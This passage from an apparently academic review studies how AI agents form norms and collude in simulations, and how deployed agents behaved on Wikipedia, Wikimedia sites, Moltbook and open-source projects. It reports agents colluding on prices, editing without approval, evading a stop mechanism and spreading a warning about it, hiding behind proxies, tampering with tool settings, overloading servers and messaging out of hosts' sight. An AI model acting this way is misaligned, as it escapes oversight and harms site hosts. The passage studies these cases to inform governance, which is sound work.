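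Vallinder and Hughes end their study of generosity by asking how to build agents that learn to cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude. Measuring how well agents get along cannot answer this question, because beneficial cooperation and collusion would score the same.

### Conventions without a designer

Agents can also develop conventions that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents meet in random pairs and choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. With each of the four models tested, the group still settled on a single letter, and with three of them it did so within about 15 rounds.

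Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even where individual agents had shown no preference for them. Ashery and colleagues traced this in agents that used Llama 3.1 and chose between Q and M. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, an agent chose M next 85% of the time. After playing Q and then M with the same result, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this one built up over many meetings until M had a clear advantage.

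Once a convention existed, the researchers added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with.

These results add another rival explanation for differences between communities. Two groups of agents with equally considerate operators could settle on different conventions by chance or because of quirks in the model, and then clash when they met. Their operators might not know the conventions existed.

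Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just have reproduced what they had read, since the experiment is a version of the "naming game", which researchers have written about for decades. This is a fair objection to the claim that the conventions emerged spontaneously. It matters less to a host, who has to deal with the conventions whether agents invented or remembered them. Familiarity with the game also doesn't obviously explain why M should beat Q.

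### How much is the rule and how much is the model?

The market study varied both, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows the average collusion grade for each model or pair of models, based on 15 runs per cell.

| Sellers | No governance | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
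| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforced rules lowered the grade in every row by at least 0.86, which is more than the largest difference between any two rows without governance (0.80). In a standard breakdown of the variation among the 18 averages, the regime accounts for about 78% and the sellers' models for 12%. The remaining 10% comes from regimes working differently for different models, or from chance. For example, the written principles seem to have helped Grok-4 Fast and made GPT-5 Mini worse.

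These percentages apply only to this market. Weaker fines would have reduced the share due to rules, and a more varied set of models would have increased the share due to models. In the contribution game without a manager, where the rules were the same for everyone, cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Models seem to matter most where the rules leave the choice open, because large enough penalties for selfishness give cooperative and calculating models the same reason to behave well.

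*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore favours evaluations that specify the environment over those that treat cooperation as a fixed trait of a model. Vallinder and Hughes's results support this. Their punishment rule helped Claude agents and impoverished Gemini agents, which nobody could have predicted from the rule alone.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied both rules and models, across four games. But neither they nor Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the norms of a community of operators. Researchers could do this by asking people from two real communities, such as the bot operators of two Wikipedias, to write the agents' prompts. They would run every prompt on the same models under the same rules and see whether agents with prompts from one community shared the server better. A difference that persisted across several models would be hard to explain except by what the operators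 wrote.

### Prompts in place of operators

In most of these simulations, a prompt stands in for the operator, and no one can step in after a run has started. Like the laboratory experiments, they therefore leave out the norm that operators should respond when their agents cause trouble.

The populations are also small and uniform. GovSim has five agents, the market simulation has two, and most runs use copies of a single model. Lee and colleagues mention a simulation with 10,000 agents, but its agents had cooperative goals and its designers fixed the rules. Copies of one model may agree more easily than agents from different companies, or they may all make the same mistake at once. In the market study, mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, which is some evidence that using copies doesn't distort the results, but the study tested only three models.

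The time scale is also short. Fifteen rounds are enough to show that false reports are advantageous, but not whether operators would eventually leave a platform where they kept losing honest agents to such reports.

Models may also have encountered the games in training. The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons appear in many textbooks, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that a game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. A difference between two models could then reflect their exposure to the game rather than how they would treat an unfamiliar server. Guo and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing the orchard's hidden rules at random from about 60 million possibilities, so no model could have learned the answer in training. Every model could still have learned that overpicking ruins an orchard, yet none of the orchards survived.

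## Observations of AI agents deployed in shared online spaces

Deployed AI agents, unlike those in simulations, have operators who can rewrite a prompt, answer a complaint or switch the agent off. In several cases from 2026, agents appeared on sites whose hosts had not agreed to their presence. These cases are known only because somebody noticed them, so they are a poor guide to how most agents behave.

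### An unapproved agent on the English Wikipedia

In early March 2026, volunteers who check new articles on the English Wikipedia noticed that an account named TomWikiAssist wrote like a language model. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, the account had edited pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles, at least one of them competent enough to pass a casual review. After the volunteers flagged the problem on 6 March, the account replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own, and put a notice saying so on its user page.

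An administrator named Lebleu blocked the agent's account as an unapproved bot, ForkLog reports. Nobody had asked the Bot Approvals Group for permission. In its blog post *The Interrogation* (2026), the agent called the block fair. It also claimed to have been editing for weeks, but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the first week of March.

Another editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. When an editor tried this again about a week later, it had no effect. The agent accused that editor of harassment, citing Wikipedia's rules of conduct, and then lost the right to edit even its own discussion page. The accused editor looked through the project's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. CyberBot II's developer also changed his code after complaints, but to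 stop the damage. If the editor was right about the timing and the reason, this operator's change made the agent harder to stop.

The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is the technology chief of a financial AI company. He told the news site 404 Media that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that his agent could probably do a decent job of adding them, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). He told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and made the changes without his approval. He called the ban an overreaction. Duke's Sanford School lists a later interview with him titled "I was surprised how upset some people got".

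Jacobs's surprise suggests that he judged the agent by whether its additions were useful, while the editors also cared about who had agreed to them and who would be responsible for them. An operator can't feel bound by an expectation he doesn't know about. But ignorance only partly explains why neither Jacobs nor the agent acted on the approval rule. The agent could quote Wikipedia's conduct rules once it was in a dispute, and the approval rule was just as public.

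The agent's complaints are weak evidence of what it would do unprompted, because Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used residential proxies, connections that make traffic seem to come from private homes. It stopped editing without argument, and an administrator blocked it. Lebleu thought Wikipedia was lucky that TomWikiAssist had operated openly, since other agents have reason to hide what they are. Editors had been discussing the danger of hidden agents since mid-February. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that an agent can edit at a human pace, so a rule based on speed would not cover it.

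### The March 2026 guideline

English Wikipedia banned text from language models about two weeks after editors flagged TomWikiAssist, so the ban was not the reason for the block. Futurism and Gizmodo both date the decision to 20 March. Futurism, following 404 Media, gives the result as 40 to 2, while Adair reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The two accounts are compatible, but a tally may misrepresent the procedure, because the Wikimedia Foundation says volunteers reached a consensus through discussion.

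Wikipedia's *Writing articles with large language models* prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite article content. The previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still accept a model's suggested refinements to their own writing after checking them, and they may use a model to translate articles from other editions under separate guidance. Wikipedia labels the new text a guideline, which editors should generally follow but which allows exceptions, although news reports called it a policy.

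In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the guideline taken alone is closer to a norm than a rule, because it sets no penalty. It mentions sanctions only to restrict them. Some people write rather like language models, so style alone is not enough evidence to sanction an editor. This protects innocent editors, but volunteers have to check the text against its sources, which takes longer.

Lebleu, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, also proposed the guideline. According to Adair, Lebleu said that it addresses growing problems with both people and agents, and that an agent can cause disruption around the clock. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) repeats one editor's description of the change of mood as a shift from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry". The community's norm became stricter within a few months, and one agent's conduct was at most part of the cause.

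The guideline applies to text rather than agents. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph breaks it without running a bot, while an agent that only repaired broken links could comply with it and still need approval. In September 2026 the English edition also switched on a tool that warns people when they paste text with traces of chatbot output. Detection was still changing in October, when IBTimes UK interviewed Lebleu about it for *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). If editors found fewer AI-written articles, it would therefore be hard to tell whether people had stopped submitting them or had become better at hiding them.

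### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published an investigation into agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", areas of a wiki set aside for practice, and none were on pages that general readers would see. A few edits, which the Foundation considers potentially malicious, changed the settings of a citation tool. Nobody had sought the community's approval for any of the edits.

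The agents also made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that answers questions from Wikidata. The Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It also found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate, although some had left notes about their tasks on a note-taking tool it hosts.

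Wikipedia's approval process applies to editing, and most of these edits did little harm. Reading was the more likely source of damage, and it requires no approval. A site can therefore have thorough rules for bots and still have little control over the way agents affect it most.

Many headlines, including *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), call the agents rogue. That may be right for the attempts to misuse tools. But an operator could easily have assigned the crawling, in which case the overload would resemble the earlier problem of five selfish operators more than a failure of control. The Foundation's evidence comes from its own servers and can't show what OpenAI had told the agents to do. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's questions for *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026).

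Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had used a rarely maintained German wiki to exchange messages, Fortune (2026) reports. Together with the Foundation's findings, this suggests that an active host matters. Wikimedia has a security team and volunteers who review changes, while a mostly inactive wiki has few people to notice or remove anything.

The comparison proves little, however, because the agents may have had different tasks on the two sites, and the Foundation may have missed some of what they did. Wikimedia's active community also did not catch everything quickly. The outage was in May, and the Foundation began investigating only after reports of agents breaking into other websites.

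Chance could also explain the contrast. A place to leave messages is useful only if others look there, so choosing one is a coordination problem. If a few agents happen to write on one site and others find their messages, that site becomes the best place to write, whoever maintains it. Volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). But a list of such sites leaves out sites that agents visited without leaving messages. OpenAI's records could supply those missing cases and let researchers check whether agents were less likely to gather on sites with active maintainers.

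### Contributions to open-source software

Open-source projects receive similar visits from agents. An outsider proposes a code change in a *pull request*, which a project maintainer reviews and accepts or declines. In April 2026, a discussion about the software behind the OpenStreetMap website addressed how to handle pull requests that people had produced with AI and almost no effort. Norman (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, doubted that a written policy would solve the problem, because it helps only those willing to be helped and careless contributors are unlikely to read it.

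Norman had also considered being stricter with requests that fail the project's automated checks, but he found in the data that most of the AI requests passed. Such checks can catch code that breaks something, but they can't measure whether anyone wants the change. TomWikiAssist's better articles posed the same problem because they were competent but still unwelcome.

Other projects have made a person responsible for AI-assisted contributions. *Add AI policy*, a proposal for the documents in which developers suggest changes to Bitcoin, would require a human author who fully understands the contribution. A reviewer suggested stating that the author must also verify it before submitting, and cited the 2026 policy of Debian, a free operating system. Under that policy, AI-assisted work must meet the usual standard and the contributor remains responsible for it.

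Such a requirement could reduce waste even if no maintainer can tell which requests came from an AI. Suppose a contributor needs one minute to have an agent write a change and a maintainer needs 30 minutes to review it. A contributor who ignores the maintainer's time will send anything that seems worth a minute of their own. If contributors must first spend 30 minutes understanding the change, they will send only what seems worth about half an hour. But the requirement affects only people who follow it, because a maintainer can rarely see whether someone has read the code, so Norman's objection to written policies applies here too.

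The evidence so far does not establish how much these rules help. A large project with many repositories could introduce a rule in a randomly chosen subset and compare the hours maintainers spend on each accepted change with and without the rule. Counting only the requests that disclose AI use would be misleading, since a rule against careless use also gives people a reason to stop disclosing it.

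### Norms on Moltbook

The agents on Wikipedia and in open-source projects mostly dealt with human hosts. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, agents from thousands of operators deal with one another, so researchers can look for norms among them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month in January and February 2026. It found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on norms specific to each community on the platform, and enforced these norms across community boundaries. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) uses a public archive of the site to study how agents respond when others post instructions, some of them risky. It reports that agents pushed back against some posts and not others, which it calls "selective social regulation".

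Similar behaviour among agents is weaker evidence of a norm than enforcement. Agents in a community may write alike because they run on the same model, because each has just read the others' posts, or because owners with similar tastes sent them there. None of these explanations requires an agent to expect anything of the others. Replies that criticise a post for breaking the community's standards are closer to the disapproval that upholds a norm, but a language model may also write them because people on similar forums often do.

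Upvotes on Moltbook are also very unevenly distributed. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. The average post in that group got about 260 times as many upvotes as the average post outside it. Agents that respond to upvotes may be imitating a small number of popular posts.

The larger difficulty is that people direct many of these accounts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an agent, but Li's timing data suggested that a person had probably intervened in more than half of the accounts examined, and Luo and colleagues found that agents resembled their owners. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges the debate about human presence. Among about 185,000 active agents, roughly an eighth of the 1.5 million that had registered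 within weeks of the launch, it finds many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities. Agents trained on human writing might well produce such patterns, but people posting through their agents would produce them too.

Researchers could repeat these analyses on the roughly 1,500 accounts in Li's sample that posted most regularly. If those accounts converged on local norms just as strongly, people typing the posts could not be the main reason, though owners' standing instructions still could be. To rule out the instructions, researchers would have to register new agents with identical instructions, assign them to communities at random, and see whether they came to follow different norms.

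TomWikiAssist also posted on Moltbook to warn other agents about the string that editors had used against it, and one agent replied with sympathetic advice. The exchange is hard to interpret because the operator may have encouraged TomWikiAssist to write about its experience, but it illustrates how a norm of mutual help among agents could cause problems for their hosts.

### What hosts need from operators they have never met

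An approved Wikipedia bot comes with information that helps editors hold its operator to account. The agents in the two Wikimedia cases lacked most of that information.

| | Approved Wikipedia bot | TomWikiAssist | Agents attributed to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it visibly an agent? | Yes, from its account | Only after editors had flagged it | The Foundation had to investigate |
| Did the community approve its task? | Yes | No | No |
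| Who answers for it? | The operator named on its user page | The agent named its operator after the block | OpenAI, if the Foundation is right |

The Foundation demands, at minimum, that AI companies run their systems so that non-profit website owners can easily identify them and choose how they interact with the site. Signed requests, which crawler operators have begun to use, could meet the first part of this demand. But a signature proves only that the same key signed two requests. A registry would have to link each key to an operator and keep the details current so that hosts could contact the operator. Reid and colleagues noted that such infrastructure is still immature.

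A registry that linked every name an operator used to that operator could also stop operators from escaping penalties by changing names. But someone would have to check the entries, because agents can invent operators just as easily as they can invent sources.

Privacy is a serious objection to a public list of everyone who runs an agent, since it would expose hobbyists along with companies. TomWikiAssist gave out its operator's full name without being asked, which put editors in a difficult position because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a contributor's identity, and many editors work under pseudonyms. To handle ordinary complaints, a host needs someone who reads messages, can stop the agent and has something to lose, but it doesn't need that person's legal name. An operator with a long-standing pseudonymous account meets these conditions, and Wikipedia treats its bot operators roughly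 this way. A court would need the legal name, which a registry could hold privately and release only under a court order. That would protect operators from angry editors but not from a leak at the registry.

Operators often know about an incident before the host does. According to Fortune, OpenAI confirmed the incident on the German wiki only after Reuters reported it. In a statement carried by Euronext, OpenAI said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and working on a framework for reporting misbehaviour. It has also begun to notify hosts. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has told Australian governments about six of their sites, and that the company's review covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day.

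A month at that rate comes to over $15 million. Few operators could afford such a search, though most would have less to search through. It would probably be cheaper to record the outside sites each agent visits as it visits them. A useful notice would give the dates and network addresses involved, so that the host could find the activity in its own logs. The Wikimedia Foundation instead had to start from its logs and try to work out whose agents were involved.

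Public incident lists are less useful to an individual host. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, appeared after the press coverage and has a software-generated summary. Such a list can help researchers count cases if they remember that it favours those that reached the news.

Liability would give operators a reason to prevent damage whether or not they share the host's norms. Greig reports that at a Senate hearing shortly before the Foundation's statement, members of both parties suggested making AI companies liable for what their agents do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. Even if the benefits outweigh the damage overall, the people harmed may not share in them. Novaknown makes this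 point about Wikipedia, whose donors pay for the servers and the staff who trace the traffic.

Like the fines in the server example, liability deters carelessness only if hosts can identify the offender often enough. An operator who saves $300 by not supervising an agent has little reason to worry about a one-in-ten chance of paying for $1,000 of damage. Liability also works badly against someone with no money, and a small website may not be able to afford to sue.

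All these measures could shut out people who have done nothing wrong. A company with a legal department can register its agents, sign their requests and insure itself against claims, while a student with one research crawler may give up. Hosts could limit this by letting anyone's agents read pages at a low request rate and requiring registration only before an agent edits or makes heavy use of the servers. An operator could still split a large job among many slow, unregistered agents, so the host would also need to limit total unregistered traffic. Honest small operators would then share that limit with operators who were avoiding registration.

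Who writes the standards also matters. Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* argues that hosts should help govern the foundation, which deals with how agents work together, because a system designed only for agents' convenience would be unfair to those who maintain what the agents use. This is Ostrom's principle of collective choice applied to hosts. Small operators and the owners of quiet wikis have an equally good claim to take part but are much less likely to have anyone to send.
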